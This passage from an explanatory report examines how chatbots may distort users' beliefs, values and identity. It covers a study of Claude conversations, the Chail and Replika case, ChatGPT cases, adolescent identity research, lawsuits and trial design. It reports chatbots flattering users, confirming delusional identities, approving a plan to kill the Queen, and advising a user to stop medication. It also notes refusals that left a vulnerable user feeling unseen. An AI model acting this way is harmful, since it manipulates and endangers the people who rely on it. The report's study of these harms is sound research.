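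This looks more like the agreement seen in the experiments on quarrels than like a system pursuing a plan for its users. It also means that users' own requests accounted for much of the distortion. Both the potential for distortion and signs that it had occurred were more common among people who were vulnerable, dependent, attached to the AI or deferential to it. These are correlations, and a person going through a divorce, for example, is more likely to send a message they regret whether or not Claude wrote it.

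### Regret and approval

In one group of about 50 cases, users sent messages that Claude had drafted or coached them to write, then regretted it. A model-written summary of the group includes the phrases "it wasn't me" and "I should have listened to my own intuition", which are illustrations and may not match any user's exact words.

Regret of this kind is evidence of a bad action, and perhaps of a damaged relationship, but it also suggests that the person's identity was intact, because someone who recognises that a message wasn't like them still has a sense of what they are like. Another group of about 50 people had acted on conspiracy theories and other distorted beliefs that Claude had endorsed. Some had ended relationships, lost money or got into legal trouble, and most still held the belief. They are closer to the music student, who also approves of what happened to him.

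Sharma and colleagues looked at approval in a separate set of more than 500,000 conversations that users had rated with a thumbs up or down. Conversations with moderate or severe potential for any of the three distortions received more approval than average. So did conversations with signs that a belief had actually become distorted. Approval was well below average where there were signs of distorted actions or value judgments, presumably because those signs include regret. (The set apparently did contain a few conversations that the model placed in the last category, unlike the main sample.)

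A thumbs up applied to the whole conversation, and we can't know how the same users would have rated a reply that sent the question back to them. People who want a verdict tend to be pleased when they get one. Nor does the preference necessarily pass into training. The researchers took a reward model trained to favour helpful, honest and harmless answers and had it choose among Claude's answers to 360 prompts designed to invite trouble. It neither raised nor lowered the rate of disempowering answers by much. (For how training on approval can go wrong, see "Why would an AI system steer people at all?".)

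### The rise during 2025

The share of rated conversations with moderate or severe potential rose between late 2024 and late 2025, most sharply around June 2025, but stayed below 10%. Signs of actual distortion rose that summer and fell towards the end of the period.

Anthropic released Claude Sonnet 4 and Opus 4 shortly before the sharpest rise, so the new models may have contributed. But the increase took several months, and new models alone should have raised the rate at once. People also began to discuss risky subjects more, but this can't fully explain the increase because the rate rose within those subjects too. Users may have become more willing to confide in Claude as they got used to it.

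The people who leave ratings may also have changed. Suppose 1,000 people rate a conversation in one month, 500 to complain about faulty code and 50 after a conversation with potential for distortion. If a better model halves the complaints about code, 750 ratings remain, and the share with potential for distortion rises from 5% to 6.7% even though conversations have not become riskier. Sharma and colleagues consider several of these explanations likely and do not attribute the rise to any one of them.

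### Why one transcript cannot show a changed identity

To show that a chatbot changed someone's identity, researchers would need to know how the person saw themselves before and afterwards, and whether the difference lasted. They would also need some idea of what would have happened without the chatbot. A transcript contains only what the person chose to type on one occasion. A woman who tells Claude that she is a prophet may have believed it for decades or for only a few days. Because of privacy restrictions, the researchers examined each conversation separately and could not follow anyone from one to the next.

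The music student would hardly have appeared in their results. An accurate answer about salaries would score "none" for distorted belief. His questions about internships might score "mild" for action, since he asked for advice but made the decision himself. Hundreds of conversations like that would add nothing to the headline figures, even if they led him to choose banking over the cello.

Situational disempowerment is also a narrower idea than self-actualisation harm. It concerns how well people see, judge and act in their circumstances, not how good those circumstances are. Sharma and colleagues count someone as empowered if they value deep friendships, understand the people around them and make every effort, but live too far from anyone who wants the same. If an assistant's advice had led that person to move there, Gabriel and colleagues' definition of self-actualisation harm could still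 cover the result. Losing a skill counts as disempowerment only if people need it to see, judge or act by their own values, so losing the ability to navigate by the stars would not count.

The study discusses how single instances might add up. People who act on false beliefs or borrowed values end up in situations that reflect them, much as some people "lose themselves" for decades in a relationship. This is close to self-actualisation harm, but it is an argument about what could happen over years, and data from one week of separate conversations can't test it.

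### What users say happened to them

Asking users avoids some of these problems, because people can describe what happened after the conversation ended. For *From Lived Experience to Insight*, Chandra, Naik and colleagues (2025) surveyed 283 people between July and September 2024. They looked for US adults who had personal experience of mental health problems and had suffered a negative psychological effect from using conversational AI, so we can't use the survey to estimate how common such effects are. About 70% of the 290 incidents they analysed involved ChatGPT.

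Chandra and colleagues used the answers to draw up a list of 21 psychological harms in six groups. One group, "harm to identity and self-perception", has four parts. Some participants thought less of themselves after comparing themselves with the AI. Some had an existential crisis, including one who asked for help with social anxiety, received suggestions that seemed unattainable, and felt dread for a week. Others felt a loss of individuality when the AI did not recognise what was particular about them, or a loss of agency because they could not understand or predict how it worked.

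In these accounts, people were more likely to feel that their individuality had gone unrecognised when a chatbot gave a generic answer or refused to help than when it flattered them. The researchers illustrate this with Jane, a composite character with a history of addiction and depression, who feels unseen when an AI turns her away. This is a problem for developers, because a refusal meant to protect a vulnerable user may hurt her. It also suggests that studying only the conversations with the highest approval ratings would miss some kinds of harm to identity.

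Other answers come closer to self-actualisation harm, though the researchers filed them under different headings. One participant said a false sense of friendship with an AI had let them "withdraw from my personal development". Another worried about thinking less critically after relying on AI for ideas. A third distrusted their own senses after the chatbot suggested that past schizophrenia might explain noises they had heard at home.

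Participants said the effects lasted a few days in 34.1% of incidents, a few weeks in 27.6%, and a year or more in 7.6%. These figures cover harms of every kind, and many of the incidents involved distress or lost trust in the technology, which do not by themselves amount to a change in identity. People can also report only what they noticed and blamed on the AI, so a survey like this would capture the participant who distrusted their senses but not the music student.

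### Jaswant Singh Chail

On Christmas Day 2021, a royal protection officer found Jaswant Singh Chail in the grounds of Windsor Castle. Chail was masked and carrying a loaded crossbow, had been there for about two hours, and told the officer he had come to kill the Queen (BBC, 2023). In the weeks before, he had discussed his plan with "Sarai", a companion he had created on the app Replika and regarded as his girlfriend. On 5 October 2023 (Courts and Tribunals Judiciary, *R -v- Chail*, 2023), Mr Justice Hilliard sentenced him at the Central Criminal Court in London to nine years in custody and a further five on licence, with treatment in hospital first.

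Much of what led Chail there came before Sarai. He wanted revenge for the 1919 massacre at Jallianwala Bagh in Amritsar, where British-led troops shot hundreds of Indians. Prosecutors said he had earlier applied for military and police jobs to get close to the royal family. The judge found that he had homicidal thoughts, and acted on them, before he became psychotic.

The chatbot responded to Chail's plan to kill the Queen with approval, affection and reassurance, whereas a person who loved him would presumably have been alarmed. Chail told the chatbot, Sarai, that he was an assassin of the Sith, the villains of the *Star Wars* films, and it replied that it was impressed. It called his plan wise and assured him that he was well trained. When he asked whether it still loved him knowing that he was an assassin, it said that it did.

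The psychiatrists disagreed about Chail's state of mind. Nigel Blackwood, for the prosecution, saw no fundamental breach with reality, and pointed out that Chail had planned carefully and tried to apologise. Christian Brown, who had treated Chail at Broadmoor, a secure psychiatric hospital, thought that Chail's sense of purpose and his relationship with Sarai were "really pertinent" to a diagnosis of psychosis, according to the BBC. Sarai affirmed an identity Chail had invented, but it did not supply his grievance or his target, and we can't know whether he would have climbed the wall without it.

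### Hallucinating with a chatbot

Chail is the central example in *Hallucinating with AI* (Osler, 2025; published in *Philosophy & Technology* in 2026), a philosophical account of such cases. People usually say that an AI "hallucinates" when it states something false. Osler argues that this makes the process sound too one-sided, because people can also come to hallucinate *with* an AI.

Osler's argument starts from distributed cognition, the idea that thinking can take place partly in the tools and people around us. In the standard example, from the philosophers Andy Clark and David Chalmers, Otto has Alzheimer's disease and keeps a museum's address in a notebook, which he relies on as other people rely on memory. Osler thinks this is a matter of degree. A tool becomes a bigger part of someone's thinking the more they consult it, trust it and adapt it to themselves, and a chatbot with a memory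 can score highly on all three.

False beliefs can then start with the chatbot or with the user. If Otto asks a chatbot for his favourite places and it adds a museum that doesn't exist, the mistake becomes part of how he remembers New York. Chail's false belief started with him, and the chatbot helped him store it, develop it and plan around it.

He could have written the plan in a notebook, but a notebook could not have responded with admiration. Osler argues that a chatbot serves both as a tool for thinking and as something like another person. This matters because people rely on one another to check what is real. If Osler hears a ringing noise, she asks her partner whether he hears it too, in case it is her tinnitus. A chatbot seems to offer the same check, but it usually starts from whatever the user has told it. When she asks the chatbot Claude how to recover a fortune that her mother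 has hidden in a Swiss vault, it offers advice on Swiss law and on talking to her mother, and doesn't question whether the fortune exists.

More speculatively, Osler wonders whether Sarai led Chail to act on his delusions by making a private belief seem shared. Psychiatrists have long observed that people often do not act on their delusions. Eugen Bleuler, who coined the term "schizophrenia", wrote that patients who believed they were generals never tried to behave like generals. Osler's explanation seems doubtful, given the judge's finding that Chail was already acting on homicidal thoughts before he became psychotic. People also acted on delusions long before chatbots existed. In 1843 Daniel M'Naghten, who believed that the Tories were persecuting him, shot the prime minister's secretary.

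The less dramatic part of Osler's argument is stronger and does not depend on accepting distributed cognition. A man who tells a chatbot only his side of a break-up can get a polished account in which he is the injured party, and he may come to think of himself that way. Fact-checking would not help much because, as in the experiments on quarrels, the chatbot has only one side of the story. A less agreeable chatbot might ask how he treated his partner, but Live Science's *AI hallucinations work both ways, study shows* reports Osler's view that companies whose profits depend on engagement would lose money by building one.

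### Prophets, "Breakers" and a new mathematics

The press often calls such cases "AI psychosis". Hudon and Stip (2025) use the phrase as a descriptive label, not a new diagnosis. They suggest that chatbots may shape how psychotic experiences begin or what form they take, which does not rule out pre-existing causes.

In one group of conversations in the Claude study, users claimed to be time travellers, cosmic warriors, divine incarnations or "starseeds", and Claude treated the claims as literal truth, using words such as "CONFIRMED". The claims grew over the course of these conversations, which ran from about 25 exchanges to more than 200. Claude gave similar replies to another group of users, who claimed to be prophets, shamans or God. In a third group, users believed they had a special power to awaken consciousness in AI, and the AI often agreed. The users raised the spiritual questions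 and usually made the first claim. Claude added confidence and detail, and in the summary of the first group it never suggested checking the claim with anyone else. We don't know what these people believed a month later, or how many had held similar beliefs for years.

Journalists have reported more of the background for a few people. Eugene Torres, a New York accountant, told the *New York Times* in 2025 that he had no history of mental illness that could explain a break with reality. He had recently been through a difficult break-up, and he was already taking ketamine and medication for sleep and anxiety when he asked ChatGPT about the theory, familiar from films, that we live in a simulation. The chatbot told him that he was one of the "Breakers", souls placed in false systems to wake others. It also advised him to stop the medication, take more ketamine and see less of other people. Torres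 raised the simulation idea, but ChatGPT supplied the special identity and the instructions, so it contributed more than the chatbot in Chail's case did. However, the account of Torres's earlier mental health comes from him and his family.

Allan Brooks, a recruiter near Toronto, gave the same newspaper his entire conversation with ChatGPT. It began with a question about pi. Over three weeks and about 300 hours, ChatGPT persuaded him that he had discovered a new kind of mathematics with enormous practical consequences. He had no history of mental illness. He asked more than 50 times whether the idea was real, and each time the chatbot reassured him.

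Brooks stopped believing it after he described the discovery to Google's Gemini, which had taken no part in the conversation and thought it very unlikely to be true. Some of the people with cosmic identities had consulted other chatbots as well, and took their agreement as independent proof. A second chatbot may be a useful check if it sees the claim fresh, but much less so if the user presents the claim as settled and asks for more detail. (For cases involving minors, see "Are adolescents at greater risk?".)

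## Are adolescents at greater risk?

Nearly all the experiments on agreement, values and opinions recruited adults. Influence on teenagers may go deeper, because many have not yet settled what they believe or what they want to do with their lives. Psychologists have studied this openness since the 1950s, and their work helps specify what a chatbot might disturb. It also gives little reason to think the risk ends at age 18.

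### Why identity is more open in adolescence

In *Childhood and Society* (1950), the psychoanalyst Erik Erikson divided life into eight stages, each with a central conflict. In adolescence, the conflict is between identity and role confusion. Children mostly borrow their sense of who they are from parents and other people they admire. As their bodies change and adult choices approach, they have to turn what they borrowed into an identity of their own that other people also recognise. Erikson thought societies help by allowing a "psychosocial moratorium", a delay before commitments become binding. A teenager can, for example, become a vegan, a goth or a Young Conservative without being expected to remain one.

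James Marcia developed interviews about exploration and commitment that let researchers measure identity formation. In 1966 he used them to sort 86 male college students into four identity statuses.

| | Committed | Not committed |
|---|---|---|
| Has explored alternatives | Achievement | Moratorium |
| Has not explored alternatives | Foreclosure | Diffusion |

A boy who goes to mass because his family always has, and who has never considered anything else, is foreclosed on religion. If he starts reading about Buddhism and arguing with the priest, he is in moratorium. If he then decides to remain a Catholic, he has reached achievement, though he goes to mass just as he did before. A boy who has never given religion much thought and holds no view on it is in diffusion.

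Later research kept the four statuses but suggested a less dramatic process. In 2010 Jane Kroger, Monica Martinussen and Marcia combined results from studies published between 1966 and 2005. In the studies that followed the same people over time, an average of 36% moved forward, broadly towards achievement, while 15% moved back and 49% stayed where they were. The same year, Wim Meeus and colleagues reported that 63% of 1,313 Dutch adolescents kept the same status across five surveys. Most teenagers therefore do not go through the stormy identity crisis of popular psychology, and some who reach a firm commitment later lose it without any influence from a chatbot.

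Kroger and colleagues also found that the share of people in moratorium rose until about age nineteen and then fell, and that many young adults had still not reached identity achievement. By that measure, the music student began using his assistant at the age when exploration is most common, but a rule that protects only minors would not have covered him.

### Commitment too early, or never

Marcia's scheme suggests that a chatbot could interfere with a teenager's identity formation in two ways. It could supply a commitment before she has explored the alternatives, which Marcia calls foreclosure, or it could make exploring so easy and pleasant that she never commits to anything.

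Suppose a fifteen-year-old tells a chatbot that she felt left out at her church youth group. It replies that she sounds like an independent thinker who has outgrown organised religion. She likes this description, repeats it to her friends, and stops going. Teenagers usually foreclose on their parents' views, and they at least know whose views those are. The girl may think she worked this one out for herself, since the chatbot built it from something she had said. (For the general ways in which a chatbot can enter someone's self-image, see "How could long use change a person's sense of self?".)

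Some teenagers would give considerable weight to a chatbot's view. In May 2026, the UK communications regulator Ofcom reported in *Younger phone owners, the rise of AI, and consumption over creation* that 40% of AI users aged 13 to 17 would trust a news article written by AI at least as much as one written by a person, while 43% would trust it less.

*How AI Chatbots Could Shape Children's Beliefs and Behaviour* (Children of the Digital Age, 2026) describes tests of how chatbots respond to users who already hold hateful beliefs. Researchers at the Institute for Strategic Dialogue, which studies extremism, held 180 conversations with ten AI systems about antisemitism, misogyny and hatred of migrants. They rated about one in thirty replies from mainstream systems as high-risk, and companion chatbots did worse than general assistants. Harmful replies became more likely as conversations went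 on, and they tended to reinforce conspiracy theories rather than encourage violence. These were controlled tests of up to ten prompts, with no children taking part, so we don't know whether any teenager would have adopted the beliefs.

The opposite danger, that chatbots could keep adolescents from forming commitments, is easy to imagine but harder to document. A boy could play a different character with chatbots every evening without any pressure to be the same person the next day. Friends' expectations of consistency can be annoying, but they are part of how people come to stand by things. In 2008, well before modern chatbots, Koen Luyckx and colleagues identified a related pattern they called ruminative exploration, in which people keep returning to the same questions about their future without getting closer to an answer. They found that it was associated with greater distress. A chatbot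 that will discuss the same worry repeatedly could plausibly feed this habit, but it could also help someone reach an answer. We can't tell from Marcia's scheme which is more likely.

A more awkward limitation is that Marcia's interview establishes whether someone explored, but not who selected what they saw while exploring. At twenty-one, the music student would probably count as having reached identity achievement, because he considered both music and finance before choosing. He may even have been foreclosed on music at nineteen, having played since he was six and never thought seriously about anything else. In that case, the assistant's salary figures both started his exploration and slanted it.

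People in foreclosure, who have committed to an identity without exploring alternatives, tend to report less anxiety than people in moratorium, who are still exploring. A survey of teenagers' mood alone could therefore suggest that a chatbot was helping them when it had cut their exploration short.

### How teenagers use chatbots

In November 2026 the regulator Ofcom published *Artificial Intimacy*, a discussion paper on AI companions, together with new surveys. The survey of children, reported in *Eight in 10 UK children now using AI chatbots*, covered 2,004 people aged 8 to 17 and their parents in August and September 2026. About 81% of the children had used a chatbot in the previous six months, and 35% of those users did so daily. More than half used chatbots for schoolwork, and a similar share used them to answer questions or explore interests.

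Only 9% of the children who used chatbots had turned to one for company or someone to talk to, which is about 7% of all the children surveyed. When advice is included, the figure rises to 48% of users. Among users aged 13 to 17, 35% had engaged in role-play, which could range from fighting a dragon to rehearsing a first date.

Parents may not know everything their children use chatbots for. About three quarters of the parents of chatbot users felt confident that they knew what their child used the chatbot for, and 68% thought the child used it much like a search engine. Some of these parents are presumably right, but a girl who asks a chatbot how to tell her father she is failing maths is seeking personal advice, which is different from looking up a fact.

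Other surveys seem to show that companionship is much more common. In 2025 the American charity Common Sense Media surveyed 1,060 people aged 13 to 17, and Autonomy's *Me, myself and AI* (2025) reported on young adults in the UK.

| Survey | Who took part | What they reported |
|---|---|---|
| Ofcom, autumn 2026 | UK, aged 8 to 17 | 9% of chatbot users had sought company or someone to talk to |
| Ofcom, May 2026 | UK, aged 8 to 17 | 11% had used AI as someone to talk to or "as a friend" |
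| Common Sense Media, 2025 | US, aged 13 to 17 | 72% had tried an AI companion; 33% had used one for social interaction or relationships |
| Autonomy, 2025 | UK, aged 18 to 24 | Four in five had interacted with a companion; two in five of those asked had used one for emotional advice or therapeutic support |

Age explains some of the gap between the figures, but wording probably explains more. Someone who once exchanged jokes with a chatbot character has interacted with a companion but hasn't really sought company from it. The lower figures are more useful for questions about identity, though they still represent many children.

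McStay and Bakir (2026), in *Do AI Companions Understand?*, surveyed 1,009 companion users in the UK aged 13 to 18. The sample included only users, so it doesn't show how common companion use is. Most respondents said that companions understand. This could give companions more influence, because teenagers who think a companion understands them have more reason to believe what it says about them. Trust may be more limited among slightly older users. Only one in four of the young people in Autonomy's survey trusted their companion "completely" or "quite a bit".

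### What families have alleged in court

Several families have described changes of this kind in lawsuits, most of them against Character.AI. In 2024 Megan Garcia sued the company, Google and Google's parent Alphabet after her 14-year-old son, Sewell Setzer III, died by suicide. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Disney strikes $20-million deal for Character.ai's assets* (2026), her suit alleged that he felt he had fallen in love with a chatbot named after a *Game of Thrones* character. Her complaint also said he left his school basketball team and spent more and more time alone in his bedroom.

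Two Texas families sued in December 2024, one alleging that chatbots had turned a 17-year-old autistic boy against his parents. When he complained about limits on his screen time, the complaint said, a chatbot replied that such limits helped it understand why some children kill their parents. In August 2025 the parents of 16-year-old Adam Raine sued OpenAI over his suicide, alleging that ChatGPT had presented itself as the one who truly knew him and had drawn him away from his family. ChatGPT is a general assistant, but the alleged harm to family bonds is similar. OpenAI denied responsibility in a court filing that November.

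These are allegations by grieving or frightened parents, made through lawyers whose job is to make the strongest case. Chat logs can establish what a chatbot wrote, but they are much weaker evidence that it caused a boy to withdraw, because depression can make a teenager both avoid his family and find a chatbot more appealing.

No court decided that question in the Garcia or Texas cases. In May 2025 a federal judge allowed most of Garcia's claims to proceed, which meant only that they could succeed if the facts she alleged were true. Early in 2026 Character.AI and Google agreed to settle several suits by families in states including Colorado, Florida, Texas and New York. A settlement does not establish whether the chatbots did what the families alleged.

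Character.AI filed for bankruptcy in October 2026. CNA's *Character.ai to sell app and ongoing business for $24.7 million cash* reported on 2 December that the company still faced private lawsuits and investigations by US states and foreign regulators. It had chosen a buyer for its app, subject to a court hearing the following Monday. The company stopped under-18s from talking to its chatbots in 2025, and Engadget's *Character.AI reaches a deal to sell what's left of its brand* reported that their accounts and data would not pass to the buyer. (For the laws that protect minors, see "What could developers and lawmakers do?".)

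### Someone to talk to

A gay fifteen-year-old whose parents would throw him out if they knew can tell a chatbot he is gay before he tells anyone else. In Marcia's terms, the chatbot gives him a way to explore his identity that he might not otherwise have. Whether this helps him depends partly on whether the chatbot lets him work out what he feels or tells him what he feels.

Many young people turn to chatbots because other people are unavailable. In Ofcom's survey, 29% of the children who used chatbots for advice or to have someone to talk to said that a chatbot was always there or answered faster than their friends. In a 2025 survey of UK children by the online safety charity Internet Matters, 12% of those who used chatbots said they did so because they had nobody else to talk to. The figure was 23% among vulnerable children. Internet Matters reported in a webinar on its research that children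 were asking chatbots about their feelings, appearance and bodies, which many teenagers are very reluctant to discuss with their families.

In 2025 Ryan McBain and colleagues published a survey of 1,058 Americans aged 12 to 21. About 13% had asked generative AI for advice when they felt sad, angry or nervous, and more than nine in ten of these users found the advice helpful. This is evidence of a benefit, although users would probably also feel helped if the chatbot had mostly agreed with them.

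The American Institute for Boys and Men (AIBM, 2025) lists practice in social skills and relief from loneliness among the hopes for AI companions, and displaced friendships and emotional dependence among the risks. The same boy could experience both. A month of practising conversation might give him the confidence to join a club, or it might make the club seem like too much trouble. Children with the fewest people to talk to have the most to gain from a good chatbot, but they also have the fewest people around them to notice a bad one.

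### Earlier alarms, and what time can tell

Adults have often been wrong about what new media do to the young. In *Seduction of the Innocent* (1954), the psychiatrist Fredric Wertham blamed comic books for juvenile crime, and American publishers responded by censoring themselves. When Carol Tilley examined his papers decades later, she found that he had altered and exaggerated some of his evidence. Researchers in the 1940s had similar worries about children "addicted" to radio drama.

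Social media is a precedent for persuasive AI, and research on it suggests that young people may be more sensitive at some ages than at others. In 2019 Amy Orben and Andrew Przybylski analysed surveys of more than 350,000 adolescents and found that use of digital technology accounted for at most 0.4% of the variation in their well-being. But an average can hide differences between ages. In 2022 Orben and colleagues used data that followed 17,409 people in the UK between the ages of 10 and 21. Heavier social media use predicted lower life satisfaction a year later at particular ages, roughly 11 to 13 for girls and 14 to 15 for boys, and again at about 19 for both. This was a correlation, and the study measured life satisfaction rather than identity. It is still a good reason not to assume that a small average effect means every age is safe, or that sensitivity ends with school.

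Researchers have begun similar work on AI, but they have measured different outcomes. Shunsen Huang and colleagues (2024) surveyed 3,843 Chinese adolescents twice about their mental health and dependence on AI. The share they classed as dependent rose from 17% to 24%. Mental health problems at the first survey predicted greater dependence at the second, but dependence did not predict later mental health problems. Ofcom also ran four rounds of qualitative research with a panel of children between March 2025 and February 2026. Such research can reveal new habits but can't estimate how much AI changes them.

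Neither project tracked Marcia's statuses. Time limits research on long-term effects more than any study's design does, because OpenAI released ChatGPT only in November 2022. A child who was thirteen then is about seventeen now, two years younger than the age at which exploration peaked in Kroger and colleagues' review, so nobody can yet have followed that child's identity into adulthood.

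## How could slow change be detected?

Following today's teenagers into adulthood would show how they changed, but not whether chatbots caused the changes. People change anyway, often a great deal between nineteen and twenty-one, and heavy users of chatbots differ from light users before either group starts using them. Change is also hard to measure, because someone whose standards have shifted may answer a question the same way as before but mean something different. Companies also keep replacing their models, so a person who has used one assistant for two years has probably talked to several models.

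### What to look for

Mitchell, Agarwal and colleagues (2026), in *Long-term Measurements*, list ten effects of chatbots that appear or grow only with prolonged use.

| Group | Effects | Why one conversation may not reveal them |
|---|---|---|
| Socio-affective | Attachment to the AI as if to a person; emotional dependence that displaces other people | Bonds strengthen as the AI remembers more, and social habits take time to shift |
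| Cognitive | Loss of skills; misplaced trust | Skills fade through lack of practice, and trust drifts as people get used to the system |
| Epistemic | Reinforced delusions; converging opinions; persuasion spread over many sessions; value and goal drift | Small shifts add up, though each session looks harmless |
| Clinical | New or worsening mental health problems; compulsive use | Escalation shows only across a series of sessions |

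The entry closest to self-actualisation harm is "value and goal drift", a shift in someone's higher-level goals, preferences and values under prolonged exposure. Mitchell and colleagues point out that it breaks the common assumption in training and testing that users' preferences stay fixed. They cite two papers that argue such drift could happen, but neither measures it. The entry is a good reason to look for drift, but it doesn't distinguish harmful drift from normal maturing.

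*What Social Media Teaches Us About Accumulative AI Risks* (Li, Jiang and Liu, 2026) recommends measuring system behaviour, use and outcomes separately. The music student's assistant led with income, which is system behaviour. If he began taking his worries to the assistant instead of his cello teacher, his use would have changed. Whether he finds his working life fulfilling is an outcome. A researcher who discovered the assistant's slant towards income would still need evidence that it had influenced him. If he were miserable at twenty-five, the researcher would also need evidence that the assistant had contributed.

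They also want researchers to specify which outcomes would count as adverse and why. This is difficult when the outcome is a change in values, because a new interest in pay, for example, isn't bad in itself. Their suggestions for measuring agency are easier to defend. Researchers could check whether people understood the purpose of a recommendation, considered real alternatives, and could still decline or revise it.

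### Separating the chatbot from the rest of life

Suh, Hadley and Saha (2026), in *Early Signals of Problematic AI Use*, surveyed 114 American adults a year after a five-week experiment on social and emotional uses of AI. Between the start of the experiment and the survey, 25 people began to report a mental health condition and two stopped reporting one. Neither the amount people used AI nor their difficulty in controlling that use was associated with reporting a condition at follow-up. If the researchers had studied only keen chatbot users, they might have attributed the increase to chatbots.

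In the same survey, people who had given escape as any part of their reason for using AI scored about half a point higher on a five-point scale of problematic use a year later. The problem may have come from the reasons they brought to the chatbot rather than from the chatbot itself.

Random assignment addresses both difficulties, because it spreads other influences and earlier differences roughly evenly between the groups. But hardly anyone would agree to avoid AI for two years. Stieger, Flückiger and colleagues (2021), in *Changing personality traits with the help of a digital personality change intervention*, used a waiting list. They randomly assigned 1,523 adults who wanted to change a personality trait to start three months of chatbot coaching either immediately or after a month. A waiting list is fair to participants, but the comparison with people who had no coaching lasted only a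 month.

Researchers could instead give a random half of participants a free subscription. If this raised the share who regularly use an assistant from 40% to 80%, the offer would have changed the behaviour of only 40% of that group. The difference between the groups would then be 40% of the effect of regular use, and detecting it would take about six times as many people as detecting the full effect.

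It's more practical to give everyone an assistant and randomise its settings, such as whether it remembers earlier conversations. Li and colleagues cite a three-week experiment in which repeated conversations with a sycophantic AI affected how people sought advice and how satisfied they were with their social lives. However, comparing settings can't reveal an effect that all of them share.

Even with random assignment, researchers need to measure people's values before the study starts. Wolfe and Williams (2018), in *Poor metacognitive awareness of belief change*, had people read a text and then recall what they had believed beforehand. Their recollections tended to be biased towards their current beliefs. Similarly, the student may sincerely say at twenty-one that he always cared about money, even if he did not.

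Surveys every few months would also show when a change began. If his interest in pay jumped in the month his father lost his job, the assistant would be a less likely cause. A steady rise over two years would be more consistent with slow influence from the assistant, but it would also be consistent with ordinary maturing.

Friends and relatives can help check what people say about themselves. In the coaching trial, people close to the participants noticed changes in those who wanted to increase a trait, but not reliably in those who wanted to decrease one. The student's teacher might notice before the student does that he has stopped talking about concerts. These observers are less useful if they rely on the same assistant and have drifted in the same direction.

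Surveying people some months after they stop using the assistant would show whether a change persists. Researchers could also pay a random half of long-standing users to stop, as Hunt Allcott and colleagues did with Facebook users for four weeks in 2018. Such an experiment can reveal effects that depend on continued use, such as seeing friends less often. It could easily miss changes like the music student's, because they would remain after he stopped using the assistant.

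### When the yardstick moves

Researchers who study patients' quality of life use the term *response shift* when the standards patients use to rate themselves change. In *Response shift in patient-reported outcomes*, Vanier, Oort and colleagues (2021) define it as an effect that occurs when change in the thing being measured does not fully explain the change in people's scores.

The term dates from 1979, when George Howard and colleagues studied training intended to make people less dogmatic. Afterwards, participants rated themselves as more dogmatic, although in interviews they said the training had helped them. Howard and colleagues suggested that participants' standards for judging dogmatism had changed.

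Such a shift can happen in three ways. In *recalibration*, the person's scale changes. Someone who rates their back pain at five out of ten may rate the same pain at three after the agony of a kidney stone. In *reprioritisation*, the parts of a good life change in importance, as when a person disabled in a car crash comes to care more about friendships than physical ability. In *reconceptualisation*, the person's understanding of the concept changes, as when someone who has been depressed starts to count exhaustion as part of mental health.

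Suppose the music student rates his life at seven out of ten at both nineteen and twenty-one, but he is thinking about his playing the first time and his salary the second. The identical scores would hide the change in what he values. In medicine, response shift often makes a treatment's effect harder to measure. In studies of AI influence, it could be part of the effect, because researchers want to find changes in what someone counts as a good life. Vanier and colleagues note that adaptive preferences can produce response shift.

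Howard's remedy was the "then-test". At the end of a study, participants rate themselves as they are now and as they were at the start, presumably by the same standards. The difference between the retrospective rating and the one they gave at the start estimates how far their standards shifted. But the then-test relies on memory, which is subject to the bias that Wolfe and Williams found. People who expect to have improved may also remember having been worse than they were.

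Other checks don't require people to remember their former selves. *Personality change through a digital-coaching intervention*, a re-analysis of the coaching trial, uses measurement-invariance testing, which checks statistically whether questions relate to a trait in the same way at each survey. Interviews can reveal what people had in mind when they answered. *Response shifting*, a review of 14 health studies that used such interviews, reports that all of them inferred some response shift. This may mean that response shift is common, or that researchers who look for it in interviews nearly always find it.

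Fictional cases seem particularly promising for detecting changes in values. Gary King and colleagues developed them in the early 2000s to compare survey answers from different countries. Participants randomly assigned to two groups could rate the life of an invented cellist, who loves her work but struggles to pay the rent, at the start and end of a study. Her life is the same both times, so if one group's ratings fall much further than the other's, that group's standards have probably changed.

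### When the model changes too

Suh and colleagues acknowledge that they can't separate changes in AI systems over the year from changes in the people using them. Researchers could avoid this problem by using one version of a model throughout a trial, but the results of a two-year trial would then apply to a model that hardly anyone else still used.

Alternatively, researchers could let the model change, record which version each person used, and stagger the start dates. Suppose half the participants begin in January and half in July, and the company replaces the model in September. If both groups change in October, the new model is a likely cause. If each group changes after about six months of use, the length of use is a better explanation.

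A company can change what a model does without replacing it, so Li and colleagues ask providers to report the whole configuration they tested, not just the version number. This includes memory defaults, system instructions and the objectives they set.

### How many people would a trial need?

Researchers often express the difference between two groups as d, the gap between their averages divided by the standard deviation (a measure of how much individuals vary). At d = 0.1, a difference too small to notice by talking to people, about 54% of the higher-scoring group would score above the other group's average, compared with 50% if there were no difference.

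For a trial with a 5% significance level and an 80% chance of detecting a true difference, the number of people needed in each group is approximately:

n = 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² / d²

The 1.96 comes from the significance level and the 0.84 from the 80% chance of detection. Because the formula divides by the square of d, a difference one third as large requires nine times as many people.

| True difference (d) | People needed per group | Recruits per group if 30% drop out |
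|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 175 | 250 |
| 0.1 | 1,570 | 2,240 |
| 0.02 | 39,000 | 56,000 |

In *Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values*, 47 people returned for the two-week follow-up. Akbulut and colleagues planned their five-day trial of personalisation to detect differences of 0.3. They aimed for 380 people per group because they wanted at least a 90% chance of detecting a difference that size and were testing several outcomes.

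Before Suh and colleagues' survey, a five-week experiment had assigned some people to use AI for social and emotional purposes every day. A year later, the researchers found no significant difference between those people and the others. But the groups had only 69 and 45 people, so the comparison had at least an 80% chance of detecting a difference only if it was about 0.54 standard deviations or larger. The researchers could easily have missed a smaller lasting effect.

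A dropout rate of 30% is realistic for a long trial. Akbulut and colleagues lost nearly 10% of their participants in five days, and Suh and colleagues could not follow up with 23.5% of theirs after a year. Recruiting extra participants keeps the sample large enough but doesn't correct for differences between those who leave and those who stay. The people missing from Suh and colleagues' follow-up were younger and more impulsive, and 74% had reported a mental health condition, compared with 47% of those who stayed. If chatbots affect such people most, results from the participants who remain in a long trial will make chatbots look safer than they are.

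Good baseline measurements can reduce the number of participants a study needs. If participants' values at the start correlate at 0.7 with their values at the end, adjusting for the starting values cuts the number needed per group from 1,570 to about 800.

### Small averages and large changes

A difference as small as 0.1 can affect many people if an assistant is widely used. Suppose people abandon a vocation when their commitment falls below a certain level, and 5% are below it. If commitment follows a bell curve and an assistant lowers everyone's by 0.1 standard deviations, the share rises to about 6.1%. Among 300 million users, that is over three million more people. They are not necessarily worse off, since some may be right to leave.

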